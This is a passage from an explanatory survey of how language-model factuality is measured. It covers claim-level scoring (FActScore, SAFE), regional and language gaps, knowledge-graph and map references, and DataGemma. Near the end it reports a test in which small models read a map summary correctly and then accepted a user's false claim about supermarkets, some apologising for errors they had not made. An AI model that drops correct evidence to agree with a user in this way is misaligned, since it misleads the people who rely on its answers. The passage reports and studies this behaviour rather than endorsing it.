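Each company question had one right option, but people often ask models for longer answers, such as a biography or the history of a town. These answers usually mix true and false statements, so marking the whole answer right or wrong isn't much use. Checkers instead split the text into atomic claims and report the share that a reference supports.

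### The procedure on a short biography

Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Efua Darko (born 1958) is a Ghanaian engineer who designed the Volta footbridge. She later became mayor of Kumasi and won a national award for it." A checker splits the text, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, looks for evidence and gives a verdict:

| Claim | Evidence in the reference | Verdict |
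|---|---|---|
| Efua Darko was born in 1958 | Gives 1961 | Not supported |
| Efua Darko is Ghanaian | Agrees | Supported |
| Efua Darko is an engineer | Agrees | Supported |
| Efua Darko designed the Volta footbridge | Agrees | Supported |
| Efua Darko was mayor of Kumasi | Agrees | Supported |
| Efua Darko won a national award for the footbridge | Nothing about awards | Not supported |

The score is 4/6, or 67%. The last claim shows why rewriting matters, because "it" could mean the footbridge or the work as mayor, and the wrong guess leads to a search for the wrong award. Of the two failed claims, the reference contradicts the birth year but doesn't mention the award, which Darko may well have won.

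The score depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If "Ghanaian engineer" counts as one claim, the same biography gets 3/5, or 60%. The instructions in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) require each claim to contain a single fact, keep its original meaning, be verifiable and make sense without the surrounding text. They also forbid splitting a complex sentence if that would change its meaning, so some claims will contain more information than others.

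### FActScore and SAFE

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to biographies of 183 people. Hired fact-checkers compared every relevant claim with English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims per biography, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure, which is consistent with the argument about rare facts.

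The human checks cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure with language models. The best automated versions came within two points of the human averages, but an average can be right even when many verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, but a smaller model combined with a statistical check often gave more accurate averages. Most of ChatGPT's errors were in the same direction, marking claims as supported when Wikipedia didn't support them.

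Relying on one Wikipedia page also causes errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim fails the check because the director's name is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. SAFE, a 2024 method, uses Google Search instead. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim.

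Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore and SAFE with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched the majority on 70% of claims and cost 2 cents per biography. SAFE matched it on 84%, but cost 49 cents and took almost half an hour. Their own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that fails, matched it on 89% for 7 cents, in about seven minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to FActScore, because it tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the three people could use the whole internet.

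### The methods that replaced them

Newer methods mostly try to lose fewer claims and search less. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting claims doesn't work outside biographies, and VeriScore's developers later argued that SAFE's relevance step throws away many claims worth checking. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one model to extract and check claims together. *EAVer* (2026) uses an agent that groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure, and keeps the evidence for later claims.

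Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, check simple sentences whole and break up only the complicated ones. They compared their method with four others on sentences that people had already checked. The main set has 5,020 sentences from 380 answers, and two smaller sets cover science:

| Method | Sentences given a verdict | Balanced accuracy | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96% | 53.5% | 94 |
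| VeriScore | 74% | 64.5% | 34 |
| *VeriFastScore* | 88% | 58.4% | 20 |
| FastFact | 44% | 59.1% | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 81% | 64.8% | 21 |

(All but the third row used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The searches are for the main set only, and FastFact's figure counts calls to a tool that fetches whole pages.)

Balanced accuracy averages how often a method approves supported sentences and how often it rejects unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50%, so SAFE did barely better than chance here, despite agreeing with people on 84% of claims in the other test. The two tests used different data and different measures. When most claims are supported, a checker that approves nearly everything will agree with people most of the time. One stripped-down version of Wang and colleagues' method was right on 79% of sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Adding a second search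 for unresolved details raised the share caught to 52%.

Stronger models helped only moderately. A large Qwen3 model had the best average balanced accuracy in the study, at 70.4%. Automatic checking is now practical for thousands of answers, but a single verdict is still weak evidence. A high rate of agreement with people also means little unless the study reports how many unsupported claims the checker caught.

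### Multi-FAct: national leaders in nine languages

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, used FActScore to compare places and languages. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for biographies of the people who led various countries in 2015, in nine languages. GPT-3.5 translated the biographies into English, and a small open model split them into claims. That model and a statistical check then compared each claim with the leader's English Wikipedia article. GPT-4's scores, in percent, were:

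| Language | Africa | America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| German | 62.2 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Swahili | 64.3 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| English | 60.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| French | 59.5 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 59.4 |
| Bengali | 57.9 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Arabic | 49.3 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
| Korean | 48.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 50.2 | 47.9 | 51.4 |

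Shafayat and colleagues' table gives little support to their conclusion that GPT-4 was more accurate about North America and Europe. Averaged over the nine languages, the scores are 59.4% for America, 57.6% for Europe, 56.6% for Africa and 56.5% for Asia. In English, Africa and Europe have the same score. The "America" group also includes few leaders from North America in the usual sense. Of its 20 leaders, 16 governed Latin American or Caribbean countries, two governed the United States and Canada, and two governed Australia and New Zealand.

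The differences between continents could also be due to chance. Scores for individual English biographies had a standard deviation of 8.6 points. With 20 leaders per continent, the difference between two continents has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the largest difference in English is 2.5. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring continents is less than two standard errors in all nine languages. America scored highest in six languages, but those results are not independent because they cover the same 20 leaders, checked against the same articles.

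Language made a larger difference, with averages ranging from 63.3% in Spanish to 48.7% in Korean and Chinese. Part of this gap is probably measurement error. When Shafayat and colleagues translated human-checked biographies into Chinese and back, the automatic score was 4 points below the human one. For the English originals, it was 1.4 points above. Errors of that size could account for about 5 of the 13 points between English and Chinese, though the distortion may be smaller in the real procedure, which involves only one translation.

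The choice of national leaders limits what the test can show. Nearly every head of state has a long English Wikipedia article, which makes the reference fairly complete for every continent. But models should also be unusually accurate about these people. Testing models on district governors or local musicians might reveal much larger gaps between continents, but the reference would be much worse.

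### How an incomplete reference creates a false gap

Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, and c the reference coverage. If the checker never marks a false claim as supported, the measured score is

p × c

Suppose 90% of a model's claims about each of two places are true, and the reference covers 95% of the true facts about place A and 60% of those about place B. The scores are 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% for A and 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% for B, a gap of 31.5 points even though the model is equally accurate about both.

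The calculation also assumes that the true facts a model states are as likely to be in the reference as any other true facts. A model trained on Wikipedia will probably state more facts that are in Wikipedia than this assumption implies, which would make the false gap smaller.

The assumption about false claims is clearly unrealistic, given how many unsupported sentences current checkers approve. If a checker approves a share f of the false claims, the score becomes

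p × c + (1 − p) × f

With f = 0.4, the two scores rise to 89.5% and 58%, and the false gap stays at 31.5 points. Suppose instead that two places have complete references, and that 90% of the claims about one and 60% of the claims about the other are true. A perfect checker would give scores of 90% and 60%, but the lenient one gives 94% and 76%, which shrinks the real gap from 30 points to 18. A lenient checker can therefore hide much of a real gap without reducing a false one.

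To test how the reference affects the score, Shafayat and colleagues took biographies that people had already checked and replaced the English Wikipedia articles with translated articles from other editions. The biographies stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the reference. Errors in the score were small with the French, Spanish and German editions and larger with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones, and they shrank as the articles got longer. Article lengths can differ greatly between editions, even for famous people. For 100 people with long Swahili articles, the Swahili text averaged 866 words in translation, compared with 5,003 in English.

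A gap in scores can still mostly reflect a real difference in accuracy. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia didn't support and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere listed on Google Books. If 10% of the unsupported claims about the most obscure people are true, ChatGPT's accuracy on those people was about 24%, not the measured 16%. Because the sample is small, the real share could be as high as about 26%, but even that would raise accuracy only to 38%. ChatGPT scored 80% on the most famous people, so gaps in Wikipedia's coverage explain only part of the drop, unless many of the true facts aren't online.

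### A third verdict, more references and local sources

One remedy is to separate claims that the reference contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. Suppose the reference contradicts false claims as often as it covers true ones, that is, 95% of the time for place A and 60% for place B. Out of every 100 claims, a perfect checker would then find:

| | Supported | Contradicted | Not found | Supported share of claims with a definite verdict |
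|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 85.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 90% |
| Place B | 54 | 6 | 40 | 90% |

The false gap disappears, and the 40 missing claims show how little the reference contains about place B.

Real references contradict false claims less reliably. No source is likely to state that someone did not win an invented award. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity AI. Thirteen of these each conflicted with a single Wikipedia sentence, while another seven failed mainly because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. A score that ignored "not found" would reward a model for inventing details that nobody can look up. As with the news verdicts, it is safer to report all three counts for each place.

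Current checkers also struggle to tell the three verdicts apart. On 2,468 sentences that three methods had all judged, Wang and colleagues' method had a balanced accuracy of 74% with two verdicts and 57% with three. Guessing would give 50% and 33%.

Recent tests of deep research reports, the long documents that AI agents write after many searches, already use three verdicts. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) sorts statements into right, wrong and unknown. *DeepFact* (2026) labels whole sentences as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and one inconclusive detail makes the whole sentence inconclusive. This rule penalizes poorly documented places. Suppose a sentence contains four true details, and the reference covers each independently with a probability of 0.95 for place A and 0.60 for place B. The chance that all four have support is then 0.95⁴, or 81%, for place A and 0.60⁴, or 13%, for place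 B. Details about one subject tend to be present or missing together, so the real difference should be smaller, but checking whole sentences can still widen a false gap between the two places' scores.

Adding references raises coverage. If one source covers 60% of the facts about a place and an independent one covers 50%, together they cover 80%. When Shafayat and colleagues combined the articles from all the non-English editions, the error fell almost to zero. Combining only the Asian-language editions left an error of about 20 points, which was still lower than with any one of them.

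More evidence can also make a checker miss more unsupported sentences. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of search results from 10 to 20, without the second search, the checker caught 11% of unsupported sentences, down from 16%. They think the extra text contained irrelevant material that misled the model. Sources may also disagree, but FActScore and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, assume they never do. *FactReasoner* (2025) instead estimates the probability of each claim from the logical relationships between all the claims and passages, so a contradiction between two sources can count as evidence.

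Local sources should help most with people and events that English Wikipedia leaves out. Shafayat and colleagues point out that many local politicians have no English article, and Wikipedia was also a poor reference for the Global-Liar news claims. But sources in the local language aren't always more complete. The Swahili articles, for example, are short. Regional newspapers, government gazettes and local archives may contain more, although a checker must be able to find and read them. For some facts, such as where a town is, a structured database or map may be a better reference than any article.

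### How saying little raises the score

FActScore also rewards saying little, because it excludes refusals and doesn't penalize short answers. In Min and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. Vicuna's biographies therefore contained more than twice as many supported claims and more than twice as many unsupported ones.

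Longer answers also tend to be less accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less certain ones. Early mistakes didn't seem to be the cause, because when the researchers put false details in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was as accurate as before.

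This complicates comparisons between languages. GPT-4's biographies scored 58% in Bengali and 61% in English, but the Bengali ones were shorter and contained fewer correct facts. GPT-4o-mini scored higher in Swahili (65%) than in English (54%), but it's unlikely that the model could produce more correct facts in Swahili. Most of the models wrote much longer answers in English, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

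A measure called F1@K, used with SAFE, also rewards an answer for containing enough facts. It sets a target of K supported facts, calculates how much of the target the answer reaches (up to 100%), and combines that share, R, with the supported share, P:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With K = 64, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 10/64, so it scores only 27%. An answer with 80 claims, 64 of them supported, has P = 0.8 and R = 1, so it scores 89%. *HalluLens* (2025) summarises results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest supported share, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

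A fixed target distorts comparisons between places that the reference covers unequally. If a checker can find only 30 facts about a small town, even a perfect answer can't reach a target of 64. A fairer target would depend on how many facts the reference contains about each place, which would again have to be estimated.

### ListQA and the divide between North and South

*ListQA* avoids the problem of short answers by asking for lists of known length, such as all the films that won a certain award between 2017 and 2022. People wrote its 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the correct list, and a language model judges each pair. Invented items and missing items both lower the score. The judging model's decisions matched people's on 92.8% of 3,313 items.

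The lists are hard to recall. GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, 36.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with it. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7% when it was given the right Wikipedia page, so missing knowledge was a larger problem than compiling the list.

Results varied within the Global South. African and Asian content came last, as noted earlier, but South American content was among the best answered, and for most models it had the highest score of any region outside the United States. Latin American leaders also made up most of the highest-scoring group in Multi-FAct. In Global-Liar, however, models did worse on Latin American claims than on North American ones, though better than on African ones. Averaging Latin America and Africa together as the "Global South" would hide these differences.

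The South American result is uncertain because only about 2% of the questions, roughly 180, concern South America, compared with 78% for North America, and 120 of those 180 are about Brazil. The African questions are similarly concentrated, with 240 of about 285 on South Africa and Egypt and only three on Nigeria. The question writers also looked for popular topics, so questions from different regions may not be equally hard.

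All the questions are in English, while many facts about Africa, Asia and South America appear mainly in other languages, so the regional scores reflect both a model's knowledge of a place and how much people write about it in English. Each answer key comes from a single Wikipedia table, and nobody checked the tables against other sources. A model loses points for naming a valid item that the table leaves out, which would lower scores most for regions with the least complete tables.

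## Data stores and maps as the reference: DataGemma, knowledge graphs and OpenStreetMap

Checking a claim against an article means finding the right sentence and interpreting it. A knowledge graph makes this easier by storing each fact as a short statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Naxos – country – Greece". Wikidata has statements like this about more than 100 million items, and DBpedia takes most of its statements from Wikipedia. A program can also derive statements such as "this café is in that district" from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, which records the name, type and position of each place.

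### One claim from start to finish

Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas (2023), in *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity*, built an early system for checking ChatGPT's facts in this way. Suppose ChatGPT states that the highest mountain on the Greek island of Naxos is Zas. The check has five steps:

1. Extract the statement. The system asks ChatGPT to put its answer in the graph's format: "Naxos – highest mountain – Zas".
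2. Identify the subject. "Naxos" has to mean the island and not, say, the record label. ChatGPT supplies the graph's identifier for each item, and sometimes supplies a wrong one.
3. Query the graph. DBpedia uses a slightly different name for this relation, so a search for the exact statement fails. The system then looks for statements with the same subject and either the same relation or the same object. If there are none, it collects everything the graph contains about Naxos.
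4. Compare. DBpedia gives the mountain as "Mt. Zeus", another name for Zas, so matching the letters would not be enough. The system turns each statement into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and ranks the candidates by their similarity to ChatGPT's version.
5. Report. The user sees the closest statements, their similarity scores and the graph each one came from.

Rahman and colleagues noted that a false claim can still have a high similarity score. ChatGPT wrongly gave 13 May 1886 as the birth date of Georgios Papanikolaou, the doctor known for the Pap test. The graph's statement is nearly identical but has the correct year, 1883. In the evaluation, the researchers read the top three statements and decided whether they confirmed or corrected the claim. The results therefore measure how often the graph supplied the right evidence, and a fully automatic checker would probably do worse.

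The test covered 2,000 facts about famous Greek people, places and events. The reference was LODsyndesis, a collection of 400 knowledge graphs that includes DBpedia and Wikidata:

| | Facts | Correct in ChatGPT | Correct facts confirmed | Wrong facts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 81.2% | 92.2% | 57.4% |
| Places | 500 | 63.8% | 77.1% | 49.1% |
| Events | 500 | 66.0% | 76.3% | 68.2% |

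Using 400 knowledge graphs instead of DBpedia alone raised the share of correct facts confirmed from 82.5% to 92.2% for people, but only from 74.6% to 77.1% for places. ChatGPT's mistakes about places were mostly numerical. It named the right country in all 51 cases but gave the wrong total area in all 19.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, automated the comparison too. They took 76 facts that GPT-4.1 had produced about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War, and had a program look them up in Wikidata. The program matched 36 of them (47.4%) and reported 26 contradictions. When the researchers read the contradictions, they found that 24 were mistakes by the program, which had linked a name to the wrong item. For example, it looked up "Hamlet", found the 1948 film, and rejected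 Shakespeare as the author.

After correcting these cases, Garrido-Merchán and Puente report an accuracy of 96.8%, or 60 out of 62. That figure leaves out 13 facts that the program didn't find in Wikidata and one with a relation it couldn't handle. The check confirmed 79% of all 76 facts. The published breakdown by relation lists 39 matches among 67 facts, which doesn't agree with these totals, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, nearly all the apparent errors came from confusing one name with another, and the subjects were among the best documented in the world.

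### Choosing between places with the same name

Places share names even more often than plays and films do. Liu and colleagues give the example "Rome wasn't built in one day". A program first has to recognise "Rome" as a place name, then choose between Rome in Italy, Rome in Georgia and Rome in New York State. Such programs often favour the place with the largest population or area, which gives the right answer here.

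Always choosing the most populous place with a matching name works well on average because people write more about large places. Suppose that of 100 documents mentioning Rome, 96 refer to the city in Italy, two to Rome, Georgia, and two to Rome, New York. The rule would be right 96% of the time, but wrong for every document about either American city.

A checker that makes this mistake can reject a true claim about a small town because the figures for its famous namesake are different. It can also approve a false one. ChatGPT answered the question about San Jose in Batangas with facts that fitted San Jose, California, and a checker that also picked the Californian city would have accepted them. Because the model and the checker share a bias towards well-known places, the check is least reliable for lesser-known places, where it is most needed.

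The best remedy is to use the text's other details about the location. A query for a San Jose inside Batangas can't return the Californian one. The wildfire system by Ravi and colleagues used Wikidata's records of which places contain which for a similar purpose. Containment also matters when comparing answers. In one of Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas's cases, ChatGPT gave a person's birthplace as Thessaloniki, and the closest statement in DBpedia gave it as Greece, which is consistent because Thessaloniki is in Greece. Only the next statement, which named the city of Larissa, showed that ChatGPT was wrong.

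### DataGemma: looking up numbers while writing

These systems check an answer after the model has written it. DataGemma, a pair of experimental systems from Google, instead made looking up data part of writing the answer. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how both use Data Commons, Google's open collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. At the time, Data Commons held more than 250 billion data points in a common knowledge graph.

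In the first system, the model writes a query next to each statistic. For example, it might write that renewables supply 20% of the world's energy, then add a question asking for that share. Other software identifies the place and the variable in the question, retrieves the value from Data Commons and shows it, with its source, beside the model's number. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this retrieval interleaved generation. To teach the model the format, they had a stronger model add queries to about 400 answers, and corrected the queries by hand where necessary.

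The second system, a form of RAG, fetches the data first. A small model turns the user's question into several simpler ones, Data Commons returns a table for each, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the answer with the tables in its prompt.

The order matters because retrieved data can shape only what the model hasn't yet written. In the interleaved system, the model selects which statistics to include and what to conclude from them before the data is retrieved. One published answer gives renewables' share of the world's energy consumption as "over 18.71 %". The word "over" presumably belonged to a rounder number that the model wrote first. The surrounding text could also describe a rise when the retrieved figures show a fall. Fetching tables first avoids this and makes rankings and comparisons easier, but the input is much longer, averaging 38,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process)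 and reaching 348,000 in one case.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested both systems on 101 questions. The interleaved system gave these results with a smaller and a larger model:

| | 7 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to Data Commons | 793 | 407 |
| Queries that returned a value | 366 | 114 |
| Retrieved value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own number correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
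| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

(The percentages are shares of the returned values.) The paper summarises this as an improvement in factuality from between 5% and 17% to about 58%. But most queries returned nothing, usually because Data Commons lacked the data. Counting every query, the system supplied a correct value 27% of the time with the smaller model and 16% with the larger one. (The paper also states that only 23% to 24% of queries got a response, but the counts in the table give 46% and 28%.)

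Showing the two numbers side by side is still useful. When exactly one was right, it was the retrieved number in about 95% of cases for the smaller model and 88% for the larger. But always trusting the retrieved number would often mislead a reader, since both were wrong about 30% of the time. This usually happened because Data Commons had no data for the exact question and returned something related.

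For the system that fetched tables first, evaluators found that about 99% of the statistics in its answers matched the tables. This figure measures grounding, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the system is more accurate. Only 72% to 76% of the conclusions the model drew from the numbers were accurate. The system used Data Commons statistics in its answers to only 24 to 29 of the 101 questions.

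Data Commons covered the United States far better than anywhere else, with more than 180,000 statistical variables for the country as a whole. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that the number falls steeply for other OECD members and further for the rest of the world, and that data on states and districts is scarce outside the United States. They don't break down their results by country, but a system like this would presumably return a verified figure more often for a county in Ohio than for a district in Malawi. Adding a fact-checking tool could then widen the accuracy gap between regions even if it never made an answer worse.

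### Data Commons after DataGemma

Google has since moved from training special models to offering Data Commons as a tool that any capable model can use. Google released a server for AI agents in September 2025 and began hosting it as a free service in February 2026, according to *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026). The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside data. Data Commons (2025) describes using the server with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to ground the results of a Google search in official data.

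An agent can also check what data exists before it tries to answer. One of the sample questions in Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* is "What health data do you have for Africa?" This is an improvement on DataGemma, which wrote a query without first checking whether the data existed. An agent that finds a table is missing can look elsewhere or tell the user.

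In September 2026, the United Nations replaced its old statistics portal with one built on the same software. Сизов (2026) reports in *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ* that 26 UN organisations have committed to using it and that nearly 20 had data available at launch. The UN wants 80% of its statistical datasets on the platform by 2027. At the launch, UN officials said that AI models handle official statistics poorly, citing a UNICEF test in which six models averaged 21.2%.

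Figures that are easier to access can still be incomplete or wrong. Data Commons shows where each figure comes from, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the service "cannot ensure accuracy". Jahn (2026), in *Bringing AI-Ready Data to Nairobi*, describes a widening gap between the pace of technology and the resources of national statistical offices. An agent can't retrieve data from a survey that an office couldn't afford to run.

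### Testing models on city maps

Statistics describe whole countries and districts, but people also ask about streets, shops and parks. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built GeoHaluBench, a test of what language models know about such places. They combined OpenStreetMap with Foursquare's database of places to make a knowledge graph of each city. Each graph records places, areas and roads, how they connect, and attributes such as a road's length or a shop's category.

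A program then turned the graph into 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city, in which every wrong option corresponds to a particular kind of error. One question asks whether the Silver Spoon Cafe, the Haidian Library, or neither is a place in Beijing. The library is real, so a model that picks the cafe has accepted an invented place, and one that picks "neither" has missed a real one. Other questions test attributes and relations, such as whether two roads meet.

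The researchers made the invented places by having a large Llama model suggest plausible names and then removing any that appeared in their graph. This works only if the map is nearly complete. If a Silver Spoon Cafe does exist in Beijing but nobody has mapped it, the test will mark a correct answer as a hallucination. Such mistakes should be more common in poorly mapped cities.

The 19 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did badly. The best on Beijing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 50.3%, compared with 35.5% for random guessing. Model size was a surprisingly poor predictor of accuracy, as a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 42.9% and a Llama model with 405 billion scored 41.3%. The smaller model is unlikely to contain more information about Beijing, so some of these differences probably come from biases in how the models select answers.

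Wang and colleagues found that models missed real places and relations more often than they accepted invented ones, and concluded that the main problem is a lack of knowledge. That may be right, but an unsure model would also naturally choose "neither". When the researchers added the option "Cannot determine", the models that used it most tended to fall in the ranking. The scoring counted caution as an error, as it did with "unclear" verdicts on news claims.

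The comparison between cities is weaker than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues report that models hallucinate more in less represented places, based on tests of Cairo, Kabul and Sucre in Bolivia. Averaging the seven models they tested on all six cities gives a different picture:

| | Average accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% |
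| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% |

New York is clearly ahead, but London is last, below Kabul. London's low score is hard to explain by representation in the training data, because an enormous amount has been written about the city.

The Kabul and London questions may not be equally difficult. If volunteers have mapped only the better-known places in Kabul, questions drawn from its map will be easier than questions about an obscure London side street. The detailed scores fit this explanation. On questions about whether places exist, the seven models averaged 47.1% for Kabul and 41.6% for London. On questions about how places relate to each other, where fame should help less, they averaged 34.0% for Kabul and 36.8% for London. Uneven mapping can therefore hide a real gap in model performance between cities, or create a false one.

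### Training a model on the map

Wang and colleagues also used the map data to train models. Their method, DynamicKTO, builds on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual answers, each marked good or bad. For example, the training data describes one Beijing branch of a ramen chain as a noodle restaurant (marked factual) and as a fast food restaurant (marked hallucinated).

Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and let z be a measure of how far the model's answers have shifted in general. Leaving out a constant weight, the training reward is

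factual answer: σ(β × (r − z))

hallucinated answer: σ(β × (z − r))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward rises as factual answers become more likely and false ones less likely. The setting β controls how quickly it levels off. Suppose z is 0 and a factual answer has become 55 times as likely, so that r is about 4. With β = 0.5 the reward is already 0.88, and there is little left to gain. With β = 0.1 it is only 0.60, so the model has more reason to keep moving away from its original behaviour.

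Standard training uses one β for every kind of fact. "Dynamic" means only that β varies with the kind of fact: 0.1 for whether a place exists, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes. The researchers chose these values after measuring how strongly a model preferred true statements to false ones. The preference was weakest for existence, so they gave it the lowest β, which allows the largest changes.

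The training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 35.1% to 48.6% on the version of the test with a "Cannot determine" option. The best result with a single β was 37.5%. Qwen2.5 7B improved less, from 18.1% to 24.3%. But Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 63.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the model kept its general abilities.

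The training and test questions came from the same map data. Wang and colleagues kept test questions out of the training set, but a restaurant in a test question could still have appeared in a different training question. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model would be more accurate about a city it wasn't trained on, or that it has learned to avoid inventing places in general. The trained model will also go out of date as shops close and roads change, whereas a system that looks up the map for each question can use the latest version. Wang and colleagues prefer training because retrieval takes more time and computing power for every answer.

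### Whether models keep to the map they are given

Map data only helps if the model uses it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested this with neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. A program worked out which streets a pedestrian could reach from a chosen point, then collected the shops, services and buildings in that area from OpenStreetMap, along with a population estimate. The program did all the arithmetic and gave the model a short summary of the results.

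Each model answered two ordinary questions about the neighbourhood, then one containing a false statement. The Chicago summary listed 119 places and no supermarket, but the last question included praise for the area's supermarkets being within an easy walk. A model scored one point for rejecting the statement with evidence from the summary, half a point for hedging and nothing for accepting it. With ten attempts in each city, the maximum score was 30.

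The scores differed mainly by model family. The two versions of Gemma 4 scored 22.5 and 23, and the Qwen3 models scored between 10 and 20.5. The Llama models scored at most 6.5, and the Gemma 3 models at most 4. Size mattered much less, since the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Letting a model reason before answering took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long and didn't consistently help.

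Several models read the summary correctly and then abandoned it. Llama 3.1 8B stated in its first two answers that the summary listed no supermarket, but accepted the supermarkets the user mentioned in eight of ten attempts. Gemma 3 12B apologised in six of its ten attempts for an error it hadn't made. Both models would have appeared reliable in a test with only straightforward questions.

Models did worst in Hanoi, where they earned 14% of the points, compared with 65% in Chicago and 43% in Paris. The false statement about Hanoi was that hardly anyone lives in the Old Quarter, although the summary gave 7,131 residents in 0.18 square kilometres. The summary also included a general warning that resident numbers can be very low in commercial districts, and many models treated this as a description of the Old Quarter. The low score isn't good evidence of bias against Hanoi, because each city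 had a different false statement. Perez thinks Hanoi's was harder to refute, since the area is full of shops and tourists.

All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so larger ones may resist better. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, marked the answers. It agreed with a human on 85% of claims in a sample, but less often on the questions with false statements, so small differences in these scores don't mean much.

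The test measures whether a model agrees with the map, which may differ from the actual neighbourhood. In Chicago the two probably match, because researchers had already documented the lack of food shops there. In a city where volunteers have mapped few shops, the test could mark a model correct for denying that a real supermarket exists.

### What a missing entry means

Coverage varies by subject as well as by place. In the Wikidata check, none of the nine claims about who influenced whom had a match, which Garrido-Merchán and Puente attribute to gaps in Wikidata. Perez warns that volunteers in different countries tag buildings differently in OpenStreetMap, which makes building counts and average building size less reliable than street measurements. These studies don't measure how complete either source is in each region, so they can't show how much of a regional gap comes from the reference.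 Thin coverage can lower an accurate model's score, as with FActScore.

A claim with no matching entry in a knowledge graph may be true or false. ChatGPT named the novel *The Murderess* as a notable work by the Greek writer Papadiamantis, and it also named a child of the politician Charilaos Florakis. The graph had no matching statement for either claim. The claim about the novel was true, but nobody had entered it. The other was false because Florakis had no children, and graphs rarely record that something doesn't exist.

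Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas's counts show how much a missing answer can reveal. The last column here gives the share of claims that were wrong among those the 400 graphs could neither confirm nor correct:

| | Wrong among all claims | Unresolved claims | Wrong among unresolved claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 144 | 56% |
| Places | 36% | 165 | 56% |
| Events | 34% | 132 | 41% |

For people, where coverage was best, an error was about three times as likely when the answer was missing, but for events a missing answer made little difference. Even these figures probably overstate the link, because the researchers counted a claim as wrong if they found no evidence for it online, including any that were true but undocumented.

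The value of a missing entry depends on how complete the reference is. Let p be the chance that a claim is true before the check, and c the chance that the reference contains it if it is true. If the reference never contains false claims, the chance that an unlisted claim is true is

p × (1 − c) / [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p)]

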